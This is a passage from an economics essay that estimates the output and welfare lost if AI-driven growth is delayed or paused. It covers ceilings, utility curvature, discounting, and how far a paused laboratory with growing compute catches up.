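Hyperbolic growth has to stop somewhere. Suppose output follows the hyperbola until it reaches a ceiling K and stays there. Output and the loss from a delay are then both finite. Without discounting, a delay of D years loses D × (K − x(0)), the same as on a logistic path. This loss increases linearly with K, which is unknown.

### Capping the hyperbola

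Solving the hyperbolic equation for the date at which output reaches K gives

date of arrival = T × (1 − K^(−B))

With T = 20 years and B = 0.55, output reaches 100 times today's level after 18.4 years and a million times after 19.99 years. The discounted value of the whole path, V, is the discounted output of the climb plus that of the plateau. The plateau is worth K/r on the day it begins, so it is worth K/r × e^(−r × date of arrival) today.

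For K = 100 and r = 3%, the climb is worth 108 years of today's output and the plateau 1,919, so V is 2,027. Standing still for ever would be worth 33. A one-year delay loses 2.955% of the difference:

0.02955 × (2,027 − 33) ≈ 59

That is close to the 62 years lost on the logistic path with the same ceiling. If the ceiling is a million, the climb is worth about 6,700 years of today's output, the plateau is worth 18.3 million, and the loss is about 541,000.

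| Ceiling K | Year the original path arrives | Undiscounted loss | Loss at r = 3% | Delayed economy's output in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 99 | 59 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 19.87 | 9,999 | 5,450 | 187 |
| 1 million | 19.99 | 999,999 | 541,000 | 228 |
| 1 billion | 19.9998 | 999,999,999 | 541 million | 232 |

When the ceiling K is large, the discounted loss is about 54% of K. K is then so far above all earlier levels that the delay amounts to losing one year at K about twenty years from now, and a 3% discount rate reduces the value of that year to 54% of K.

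The total therefore depends on how high the ceiling is and when the world reaches it, but the height matters much more. A ceiling ten times higher makes the loss ten times larger. To offset that at a 3% discount rate, the world would have to reach the ceiling 77 years later. With a ceiling of a million, moving the singularity date from 20 to 40 years away only cuts the loss from 541,000 to 297,000. Replacing the hyperbola with a logistic curve that has an early growth rate of 0.3 has a similar effect. The loss falls to 252,000, mostly because the logistic economy takes 46 years to get halfway to the ceiling.

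The shape of the path still determines how suddenly the gap opens and how wide it gets. With K = 100, the gap never exceeds 7.5 times today's output on the logistic path, but it reaches 59 times on the capped hyperbola and closes a year later. With K at a million, the original economy is briefly 4,400 times the size of the delayed one, and almost 99% of the undiscounted loss falls in the year after the original economy reaches the ceiling.

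That final acceleration is physically doubtful, since the economy would be doubling every day and a half by the end. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, use days or weeks as the fastest conceivable doubling time for self-replicating robots, by analogy with fruit flies. Energy may impose a slower limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that an economy running on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels can replace the energy used to make them, even if everything else is essentially free.

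If output can never double faster than once a month, the economy stops growing hyperbolically at about 3,700 times today's output and reaches a million times today's output in year 20.5. The largest ratio between the two economies falls from 4,400 to about 1,400, but the discounted loss falls by only 1%, to 535,000. Even a large error about the final months of the climb changes the total loss little, while an error about the ceiling changes it a lot.

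### How far AI could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to locate a ceiling, in this case for AI itself. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software, so an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power counts the same as ten times as many chips. The estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so they are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

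Software has the most room to improve, about a factor of 10^12, but the evidence for this figure is the weakest. On Forethought's figures, a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10^24 arithmetic operations, while GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 to train if past trends continued. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by a factor of 10^5 before it learned as efficiently as a person. Brains are unlikely to be the limit, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is an undirected process. Forethought therefore multiplies by another 10^4 to 10^10, which gives a range of 10^9 to 10^15, and takes the middle.

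For chips, at least, an estimate of the ceiling can start from a law of physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times ln 2. At room temperature this is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of about three million.

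Real chips will probably stop well short of that. A computer reaches Landauer's limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, and so runs infinitely slowly. Any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy, according to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026). Today's best logic gates typically give off 100,000 times the minimum heat, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026). Cooling the chips doesn't help, since pumping the heat out to a warm planet takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

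Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient chips could become if they are still built in the present way. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, using the lowest values they thought feasible. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, and one standard deviation is a factor of five either way. They left out reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and could in principle beat Landauer's limit, but would require a very different kind of chip.

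*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a much larger figure. By its calculation, a language model uses about 5 × 10^19 times the thermodynamic minimum energy to produce a token, the fragment of a word that such models read and write. The figure is so large because the minimum covers only the 12 or so bits in the token itself, while producing one takes about 10^12 operations. Getting near that minimum would require a model that wrote text with almost no computation. Most of the apparent room for improvement therefore depends on better software rather than better hardware, and nobody knows whether such software is possible.

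The remaining factor is the number of chips. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, so AI's energy use could grow by a factor of roughly 10^5. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by 10^9. Together, the three kinds of improvement multiply to about 10^23 on Earth and 10^32 with all of the Sun's output.

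It would be a mistake to put 10^23 or 10^32 into the formula as K. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that in recent years a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousand times more effective compute. On that scale, 10^23 is about eight such jumps and 10^32 about eleven. Eight more jumps might transform the world, but they don't translate into any particular level of GDP. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that the electricity projected for AI in the United States in 2028 could produce a novel's worth of text every day for each person on Earth, even at 2024 efficiency. Hardly anyone would become richer in proportion to the amount of text.

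The two ceilings may also be reached years apart. If AI stopped improving while factories were still multiplying, a delayed world would soon have AI as good as the undelayed world's, but its industry would still be a year behind and the gap in output would still be widening.

### Energy, heat and land on Earth

Output depends on energy as well as intelligence, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At present this amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, against roughly 238 watts absorbed from the Sun. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of the planet's energy balance. For a starting temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C, it gives

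warming = 288 × ((1 + waste heat / 238)^(1/4) − 1)

With nuclear power or any other source that adds new heat, using 80 times as much energy as today would warm the planet by about 1°C. Using 500 times as much would warm it by 6°C, which might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 4,300 times, the warming would reach 42°C and the Earth would start to lose its water.

Solar power adds less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that would otherwise have been reflected into space, about 30% of the total. Even so, Forethought's 3,000-fold increase would require perfect panels over a third of the planet, and in this model they would warm it by about 10°C. Keeping the warming to 6°C would limit energy use to about 1,700 times today's. Real panels waste some of what they absorb, so the true limit would be lower.

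Energy is probably the tightest physical limit on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to bind before materials do, because the human body shows that a capable machine can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Land looks even less restrictive. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that land use grew by only 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85% a year, or about eightfold over the period. Building upwards raises output per unit of land, and so does television, which lets millions watch a match played on one pitch.

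They also argue more generally that GDP measures value, so a limit on energy is not by itself a limit on output. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* argues that heat alone limits the size of the economy, even after the world stops emitting carbon. But that limit depends on how much value people can get from each unit of energy, which has been rising by 1.2% a year. At that rate, it would grow elevenfold in two centuries. If energy use could rise 500-fold and output per unit of energy tenfold, K would be 5,000. A one-year delay on the capped hyperbola would then lose about 2,700 years of today's output at a 3% discount rate.

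The tenfold figure is very uncertain. Abbot and Malani ask when waste heat would end growth if output kept rising at its historical rate, and the answer depends almost entirely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which they measure with β. If β is 2.5, waste heat ends growth in under 100 years. If β is 1.1, it does so in under 200, and if β is 0.9, it never does. Estimates of β for different industries range from 0.9 to 7.2.

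### Growth beyond Earth

Moving industry into space would remove the waste-heat limit, as Abbot and Malani acknowledge. The next ceiling would be the Sun's whole output, about 3 × 10^12 times the energy people use now by Forethought's figures. Even that is not so remote for an economy that keeps growing at a constant rate, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calls the full luminosity of the Sun "decidedly finite" for such an economy. The uncapped hyperbola climbs from a million to 3 × 10^12 in less than four days, which is a good reason not to believe it at that height.

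A ceiling in space could account for most of the loss from a delay even if it took centuries to reach. If output rose in proportion to energy, the Sun's ceiling would be a billion times higher than the Earth's. At a 3% discount rate, it would add as much to the loss as the Earth's ceiling even if the world reached it 690 years later.

The galaxy is different because the speed of light limits how fast it can be settled. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, imagine converting all the mass in and around the Milky Way into people who each produce $1 million a year. Their total output would be about 4 × 10^32 times today's world output. But settling the galaxy takes at least 60,000 years, and a 3% discount rate reduces the value of anything that far in the future by a factor of about 10^782. The galaxy therefore adds almost nothing to the loss at ordinary discount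 rates, but accounts for almost all of it if the future isn't discounted.

Sandberg and Manheim also show that growth cannot stay exponential in the very long run, because the volume within reach and the matter in it grow at most with the cube of time. If output also grew with the cube of time, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 0.3% smaller after 1,000 years and 0.003% smaller after 100,000. The absolute gap would keep widening, because each year would add a larger shell of space than the last.

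### Whether a high ceiling makes a delay recoverable

Those who call a delay recoverable are right that the level of output recovers fully under any fixed ceiling. On the capped hyperbola, an economy delayed by one year catches up one year after the original levels off, whether K is 100 or a billion. Raising the ceiling also hardly changes the loss as a *share* of the future, which stays at about 2.9% for a one-year delay at a 3% discount rate. The gain in survival odds needed to justify the delay therefore stays about the same, since extinction would destroy the plateau whatever its height.

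The height of the ceiling matters when the benefit of waiting has a fixed size. Suppose a one-year slowdown would certainly spare people a disruption worth 100 years of today's output. If K is 100, the slowdown is worthwhile because it loses only 59 years of today's output, but if K is a million, the loss is far larger than the benefit.

Uncertainty about K makes this worse, because the loss is proportional to K and a small chance of a very high ceiling can therefore dominate the expected loss. *How Large Can the Solar System's Economy Get?* infers from forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, at least a 16–23% chance that the solar system could sustain an economy a billion times today's. This is a loose inference from a speculative question. If that ceiling had a 16% chance of being reached on the capped hyperbola, and K were otherwise 100, the expected loss from a one-year delay would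 be about 87 million years of today's output, though the most likely loss would still be 59 years.

Successive ceilings also mean that catching up may not last. A delayed world that had caught up at the Earth's limit would fall behind again when the original path started rising toward the Sun's limit. The delayed world loses D times the height of each step, and these losses add up to D × (K − x(0)), where K is the final ceiling.

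All of these figures treat a year at a million times today's output as a million times as valuable as a year now, which is very hard to believe. Under that ceiling, nearly all of the loss falls on people who are more than 200 times richer than people today. In the blog post *Limits To Growth*, Robin Hanson calculates that ten thousand more years of current growth would require each atom in the galaxy to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's living standard. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that economics is about value, not matter, and that virtual reality could let everyone rule their own universe.

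Hanson replied by imagining someone at bare subsistence who could have today's average living standard for certain. If a life could really be 10^140 times richer than subsistence, a moderately cautious person should give up that certain gain for a chance to win the richer life only if 69 ten-sided dice all came up 1. Hanson doubts that any experience is that good, and his doubt seems reasonable. Welfare may therefore have a much lower ceiling than output, and the same formula applies to welfare. If no life can be more than ten times as good as the average life today, a one-year delay for a population of constant size loses at most nine years of today's welfare, even if output rises a millionfold.

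## Whether to add up output or welfare

If extra income loses its value fast enough as people get richer, a delay can cause an infinite loss of output but only a finite loss of welfare.

Economists usually describe this with a utility function that has a single parameter, the utility curvature η:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), or ln x if η = 1

x is income per person as a multiple of today's. The examples below assume a constant population in which everyone has the average income, so x is also output as a multiple of today's. The function assigns today's income a utility of zero, and a small increase in x from today's level adds an equal amount of utility. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to x^(−η). With η = 0 it stays constant, so adding up utility is the same as adding up output. With η = 1 an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2 it is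 worth a quarter as much.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic and philosophical literature, describes a way for people to find their own η. They consider moving money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000, and decide how much of it they would accept being lost on the way. People who would accept losing up to 40% have an η of 0.55, and people who would accept up to 60% have an η of 1. The five official guidelines and studies that Greaves tabulates all use 1 or 2, and people's insurance choices suggest 2 to 4.

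### When the welfare sum is finite

For η below 1, utility on a hyperbolic path rises with

x^(1−η) = (1 − t/T)^(−(1−η)/B)

This is another hyperbola with the same singularity date, but with B/(1 − η) in place of B. A hyperbola has a finite sum up to T only if its scale exponent is above 1, so the sum of utility is finite if

1 − η < B

If B is 0.55, η has to be above 0.45. Someone with an η of exactly 0.45 would reject the transfer from the person with £50,000 to the person with £20,000 once about a third of it was lost. Weaker feedback from size to growth raises the threshold, which is 0.9 if B is 0.1.

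With η = 1, utility still goes to infinity at T, but slowly enough that its total up to T is finite for every B. With η above 1, utility can never rise more than 1/(η − 1) above today's level, so its total up to T is also finite. The loss of welfare up to T is therefore finite at every value of η in Greaves's table, even though the loss of output is infinite.

### Logarithmic utility

As with output, the loss up to T is what the original path delivers in its last D years, minus D years at today's level. Those D years count for nothing here, because ln 1 is zero. If v is the time left before T, the loss is

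(1/B) × ∫ ln(T/v) dv, for v from 0 to D, which equals (D/B) × (1 + ln(T/D))

With D = 1, T = 20, B = 0.55 and no discounting, the loss is 7.3 log-income years. One log-income year is the benefit of having about 2.7 times today's income for one year, or roughly 1% more income for a hundred years. A loss of 7.3 is as bad as giving up a doubled income for ten and a half years.

The welfare loss also depends much less than the output loss on when the count stops. Moving the stopping point from one year before T to five weeks before T raises the accumulated loss of output thirteenfold, but raises the loss in log-income years only from 4.7 to 6.7. Anyone who thinks growth will stop following the hyperbola at some unknown point shortly before T can therefore still estimate the welfare loss fairly firmly.

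If growth stops at a ceiling K, the total loss of logarithmic utility is D × ln K, by the same argument that gives D × (K − 1) for output. The table shows the loss from a one-year delay for several values of η. The figures are in years of today's income, valued at today's marginal utility, so for η = 1 they are log-income years.

| η | Loss up to T, no ceiling | Total loss, ceiling of 100 | Total loss, ceiling of 1 million |
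|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output) | infinite | 99 | about 1 million |
| 0.5 | 333 | 18 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

For η = 1, the loss is larger with a ceiling of a million than with no ceiling, because the uncapped count stops at T, when the delayed world still has a year of growth left. If income on the original path became infinite at T and stayed infinite, logarithmic utility would too, and counting any time past T would make the loss infinite. Without a ceiling, the total loss over all time is finite only if η is above 1, and it then equals D/(η − 1).

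### What infinite income is worth

Jones expresses these amounts in years of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If being dead counts as 0, a year of life at today's income then counts as 6. With η = 2, a year with infinite income counts as only 7. Delaying infinite income by one year would therefore be as bad for each person as losing about a sixth of a year of present-day life, or two months. The 7.3 log-income years are worth about 1.2 years of life.

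Jones then asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth running for an immediate and permanent singularity. With η = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%. At the combined rate of 2% that Jones uses for mortality and impatience, ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise the value of the average year of life to 6.5. The singularity would raise it to 7, and the difference of 0.5 is 7.1% of 7. The highest acceptable risk is 2.6% with η = 3 and 93% with η = 1.01.

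Utility has an upper limit in all three of these cases, so the level of the limit matters more than whether one exists. With η = 1.01, a year with infinite income counts as 106, which is 100 units more than a year at today's income. A real economy could achieve almost none of that gain, because an income a million times today's adds only 13 units, and adding 50 would require an income about 10^30 times today's. With η this close to 1, the physical limit on output caps the loss long before the limit on utility does.

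Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but a delay loses much less than that. With the same settings and η = 2, delaying the singularity by one year would reduce the value of the future by about one unit out of 350, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points.

### New goods and longer lives

These results assume a fixed relation between income and utility, but people in the future will be able to buy things that nobody can buy now. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a medieval society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists might well find that utility levels off as people get more horses. But a middle-class person today probably lives better than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else. New kinds of goods raise the limit on utility, and if they keep arriving, welfare per person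 may have no limit.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure how far this has already happened. (Jones is the same economist whose earlier paper used the fixed relation.) They start from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, which reveals how many dollars people think their remaining life is worth. To convert dollars into utility, they need to know how the value of a dollar has changed, and they infer this from interest rates:

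growth of lifetime utility = growth in the dollar value of a life + pure time preference − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one set of data implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year (6.0% + 1% − 4.7%), a sevenfold rise over the period. A second method gives a fivefold rise. Applying a conventional utility function with an upper limit to consumption growth of 2% a year gives only a doubling.

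Consumption growing at 2% a year also rises about fivefold over those 84 years, so on this measure welfare has risen at least in proportion to income. If that continued while output followed a hyperbola with B = 0.55, the loss of welfare up to T would be infinite, like the loss of output. More generally, suppose new goods raise the upper limit on utility in proportion to output to the power a. The sum up to T is then finite only if a is less than B.

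That is a serious challenge to the reassuring totals in the table, but the measurement is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Trammell and Jones warn that if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, people may also pay more to stay alive for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, such as a loss of belief in heaven. And a relation that held while incomes rose fivefold may not hold while they rise a millionfold, since people would still have only 24 hours a day to enjoy the new goods.

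Longer life is the new good that matters most, and its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles to 200 years, the acceptable risk for a singularity with η = 2 rises from 7.1% to 30.4%. With those settings, delaying the lower death rate by a year loses more than twice as much welfare as delaying infinite income by a year. Longer life therefore makes the loss from a delay larger, but it does not make the loss up to T infinite. Each person lives at most one year per calendar year, so total welfare up to any date is finite if the population is finite and there is a limit on how good a year can be.

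### GDP as a measure of distant worlds

New goods also make output harder to measure. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better. He accepts that it is a good guide to which countries are more prosperous today and to whether a country has become more prosperous over time.

The reason is that statisticians calculate growth by averaging the growth rates of individual goods, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have plenty to eat and spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Everyone is better off than they would have been without music, but GDP eventually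 becomes far lower. If the quartets then disappeared, people would have the same food as in a world that never had music, but a lower GDP.

Another of Trammell's examples shows how much growth in GDP and utility can differ. An endless series of goods become free and unlimited one after another, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already have. No good can provide more than one unit of utility, and by the time it becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Although every good has its own singularity, GDP grows at a constant rate of 400% per unit of time, and utility rises by one unit in the same period.

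Delaying this economy by one period creates a gap whose size depends on the measure. For goods that became free during the last period, the gap is infinite. The original economy's GDP is always about 55 times the delayed economy's, because four periods' worth of growth at 100% multiplies output by e^4. The gap in utility is always exactly one unit.

Under a pure time shift, the ratio between the two worlds' GDP is at least well defined. On the hyperbola that stops at a million times today's output, a one-year delay can leave the original economy 4,400 times larger than the delayed one. But people in the richer world would mostly be consuming different things, not 4,400 times as much of everything. If a delay led to different technologies, the world with the higher GDP could be the worse one to live in.

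GDP may not reflect even a huge rise in prosperity. Trammell's central guess is that GDP in a fully automated economy would grow about a million to ten million times as fast as it does now. But he also gives about an even chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, because new goods or things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, could come to dominate spending. So a forecast of modest GDP growth is weak evidence that a delay would cause little loss of welfare.

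### The choice of discount rate

The usual formula for discounting output is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and δ is pure time preference, which Ord sets at zero. In the debate over climate change, Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 100, a one-year delay loses 79 years' worth of today's output at Stern's rate and 46 years' worth at Nordhaus's.

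Economists disagree widely about the right rate, though less than this dispute suggests. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled*. The experts' recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. At 2%, the loss is 72 years.

People who favour market rates argue that money should go where it earns the most. If other investments return 5%, funding a project that returns 1.4% is a waste, even from the point of view of future people. Greaves answers that this shows only that the other investments are better, and that the project may still be better than spending the money now. Nordhaus objects that a government that ignores market rates overrides the public's choices about the future. But people not yet born don't take part in today's markets, and market rates leave out harms to third parties.

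The argument for a δ near zero is that a headache is equally bad in any century. Kenneth Arrow replied that treating all generations equally could require people today to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway. In the climate debate, a low δ favours sacrifices now for the sake of the future. In the case of an AI slowdown, a low δ increases both the loss from waiting and the value of a future saved from extinction, but it increases the second by more.

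Neither Stern's discount rate nor Nordhaus's fits the logistic example, because both are based on growth of 1 or 2% a year and growth in the example starts at 30%. With η = 1 and δ = 0, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate that starts at 30% and falls to zero as growth stops. At this rate, the lost output is worth 4.1 years of today's income, close to the 4.6 from adding up logarithmic utility directly. For the uncapped hyperbola up to T, discounting output gives 4.8 and adding up utility gives 7.3.

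The discounted figures are lower because a discount rate is suited only to small changes. It values all the missing income at what an extra dollar is worth to people on the richer path, but people on the delayed path are poorer and would value that dollar more. Greaves gives the same warning about global climate policy, where the alternatives differ too much for a discount rate to measure the difference. When the gap is large, it is safer to add up utility and discount only for δ.

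If one adds up welfare instead of output, the disputed rate of time preference, δ, has much less effect on the size of the loss. On a logistic path, a δ of 1% reduces the total loss only from 4.6 to 4.2, and a δ of 3% reduces it to 3.5. Percentage growth is fastest at the start of that path, so most of the welfare loss comes in the early years, before discounting has had much effect.

New goods could still raise the total again. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that if AI mainly brings better products, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than now, so people will want to save more and interest rates could fall. In the model from Trammell's talk, g in the Ramsey rule becomes the growth of consumption per product. If the range of products grew as fast as consumption, g would be zero and r would equal δ. With δ near zero, the one-year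 delay would again lose about 99 years of today's income.

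## Whether a paused AI programme later follows the same path

Every loss calculated so far, in output or in welfare, is the gap between the original path and the same path delayed by D years. A paused AI programme follows that delayed path exactly only if one condition holds, and a pause that stopped AI research while chip factories kept running would violate it.

### The condition for an exact shift

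A pause of D years produces a pure time shift if growth depends only on the state the world has reached, not on the date, and if the whole state stands still during the pause. When a single number x describes the state, the requirement about growth is that

dx/dt = f(x)

with no t on the right-hand side. Suppose x(t) solves this equation, and let y(t) = x(t − D) be the delayed copy. The slope of y at date t is the slope that the original had at date t − D, which was f(x(t − D)). Since x(t − D) is the same thing as y(t), the slope of y is f(y), and the copy solves the equation too. An economy that restarts from x(0) after D years has to follow this copy, because for any smooth f only one solution passes through a given level at a given date.

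The logistic equation, dx/dt = k × x × (1 − x/K), and the hyperbolic equation, dx/dt = s × x^(1+B), both have this form. Under either equation, an economy that stands still for a year and then resumes growing follows its old path exactly one year late.

If growth depends on the date rather than on the level output has reached, a one-year pause can set the economy back by more or less than a year. Suppose output would grow by 10% this year and by 2% in every later year. If output stands still this year instead, the economy never recovers the lost 10%, and at 2% growth it remains almost five years behind the path it would have followed. With 2% growth this year and 10% in every later year, the same pause leaves it only two and a half months behind.

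The requirement that everything stand still during the pause is harder to meet. A chess game adjourned overnight resumes from the same position, but the players may have spent the night analysing it. The earlier hyperbolic example failed this requirement because ordinary growth continued during the pause.

### Slowing down for a while and slowing down for good

Most proposed rules would slow AI without stopping it. Suppose the economy passes through the same states as before, but at a fraction c of its normal speed:

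dx/dt = c × f(x)

In each calendar year it makes c years of its original progress and falls another 1 − c years behind. Once normal speed returns, the lateness stops growing. A slowdown that lasts L years therefore ends as a time shift of

D = (1 − c) × L

Two years at half speed delay the growth path by one year. Bayesian Investor's two-year pause, which slows progress in AI capabilities by a factor of five, would set them back 1.6 years if normal progress then resumed. A slowdown loses slightly less output than a standstill that causes the same delay, because the economy keeps growing a little during the slowdown. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 100, two years at half speed lose 98.8 years of today's output without discounting, compared with 99 for a one-year standstill.

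If the slowdown never ends, the path becomes x(ct), a horizontal stretch of the original. On a hyperbola that would have reached its singularity in 20 years, permanent half speed moves the date to year 40. Under a ceiling the economy still gets there in the end, and the total loss is finite:

undiscounted loss = (1/c − 1) × (K/k) × ln K

On its way up, the original path falls short of the ceiling by a total of (K/k) × ln K. At speed c, every part of the climb takes 1/c times as long, so the total shortfall is 1/c times as large. With K = 100 and k = 0.3, a permanent 10% slowdown loses 171 years of today's output, considerably more than stopping everything for a year.

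Permanent slowdowns may be rare, though. Ord points out that a change that speeds up progress only brings later events forward if somebody would have made it later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so preventing it in one place would probably only have postponed it for humanity. Similarly, an AI rule that a later government repeals would only postpone progress.

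### What goes on during a pause

Much AI work would continue under a ban on training more capable models. According to Guthmann, people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them, reorganise companies to use them, and get more out of data centres. Chip makers could keep designing better chips and building more of them. When the ban ended, a laboratory could immediately train a much larger model than the last one. People who worry about this call it an overhang.

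*Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes two simple models of a restart. In one, chips and other inputs set an underlying curve for progress, and a laboratory soon catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, which is the pure time shift. The essay concludes that the truth is somewhere between the two but does not specify where.

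It also gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Laboratories learn from each training run, so a run that uses 10^28 arithmetic operations will go better for a team that did one a tenth of that size a year earlier. Progress in AI also brings in revenue, investment, talented staff and data about how people use the models. These support further progress, and a paused laboratory gets less of all of them.

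### A laboratory whose chips keep multiplying

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a model in which the degree of catch-up can be calculated. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one leading laboratory through a "takeoff period". It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 to 1 between these milestones, and it grows according to

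dF/dt = φ(F) × (h × C(t))^ε

Here C(t) is the laboratory's stock of computing power, or compute, and h is the share used for capability research. The function φ(F) measures how productive research is with a model of capability F. In Gan's scenario, φ rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models do better research. The exponent ε is one half, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast.

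Compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the laboratory does:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(Gt)

It doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year and eightfold over the 18 months that the takeoff lasts at full speed.

The state here consists of capability and compute. If a pause froze both, the programme would later follow its original path exactly, delayed by the length of the pause. If only capability research stops, then after a year the laboratory has the same models but four times as many chips. That combination never occurs on the original path, so with a constant research share the laboratory cannot retrace it.

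It can do so on purpose, however, by using a smaller share of its larger stock. A laboratory that starts D months late and gives research the share h × e^(−GD) has, u months into its climb, exactly as much research compute as the punctual laboratory had at that stage:

h × e^(−GD) × C(D + u) = h × C(u)

At full speed, half of all compute goes to capability research. A laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of compute for this research, and it then reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late, which Gan calls the replay identity.

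The other three-eighths of its compute are free for safety research or for customers. So even when capability is on a pure shift, the services that people get from AI are not. If safety research keeps its usual 5% and customers get everything else, customers receive about 2.7 times as much value at each stage of the climb as they did at the same stage on the original path. (This uses Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute that provides them.)

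### A 12-month pause before an 18-month takeoff

Now suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and then gives capability research its old share of one half. To find out how late it finishes, divide the capability equation by φ(F):

dF/φ(F) = (h × C(0))^ε × e^(γt) dt, with γ = ε × G

The left side adds up to the work needed to reach a milestone, and that work is the same whenever the laboratory does it. The right side is the research capacity available for it. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, because compute doubles every six months and ε is one half. With t in months, e^(γt) is therefore 2^(t/12), and the capacity accumulated by date t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

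At full speed the whole takeoff needs 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. The paused laboratory accumulates nothing for a year, but by then its capacity has doubled, so its total at date t is 2^(t/12) − 2. It finishes when

2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83

which gives t = 12 × log₂(3.83) = 23.2 months. The last milestone is 5.2 months late, although the pause lasted 12.

Gan derives a general formula for a pause of D months before a takeoff that would have lasted T₀ months:

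lateness of the last milestone = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γD) − 1) × e^(−γT₀))

Putting in D = 12 and T₀ = 18 gives 12 × log₂(1 + 1/2.83), which is also 5.2 months. The formula does not contain the function φ, so for a takeoff of a given length, the catch-up does not depend on how much of the acceleration comes from AI improving its own research.

If compute also stops growing for the 12 months, research capacity at the restart is the same as when the pause began. The laboratory then needs another 18 months, finishes in month 30, and reaches every milestone 12 months late. Gan uses this version as a benchmark for estimating how much protection a year of safety research would provide, and notes that it no longer holds if compute grows.

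| When the original path reaches the milestone | Months late if compute also stops | Months late if compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 12 | 12 |
| Month 6 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Month 12 | 12 | 7.0 |
| Month 18 (end of takeoff) | 12 | 5.2 |

The path with growing compute starts a full year late and is then compressed, so it is neither shifted by a constant amount nor stretched. The delay keeps shrinking throughout the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the last milestone would be only two months late.

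An economy's loss from the pause would shrink as well. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 100 and a 3% discount rate, a one-year delay loses 62 years of today's output, while a 5.2-month delay loses about 27. The early milestones are delayed by more than 5.2 months, so the loss for an economy driven by this laboratory would fall between these two figures.

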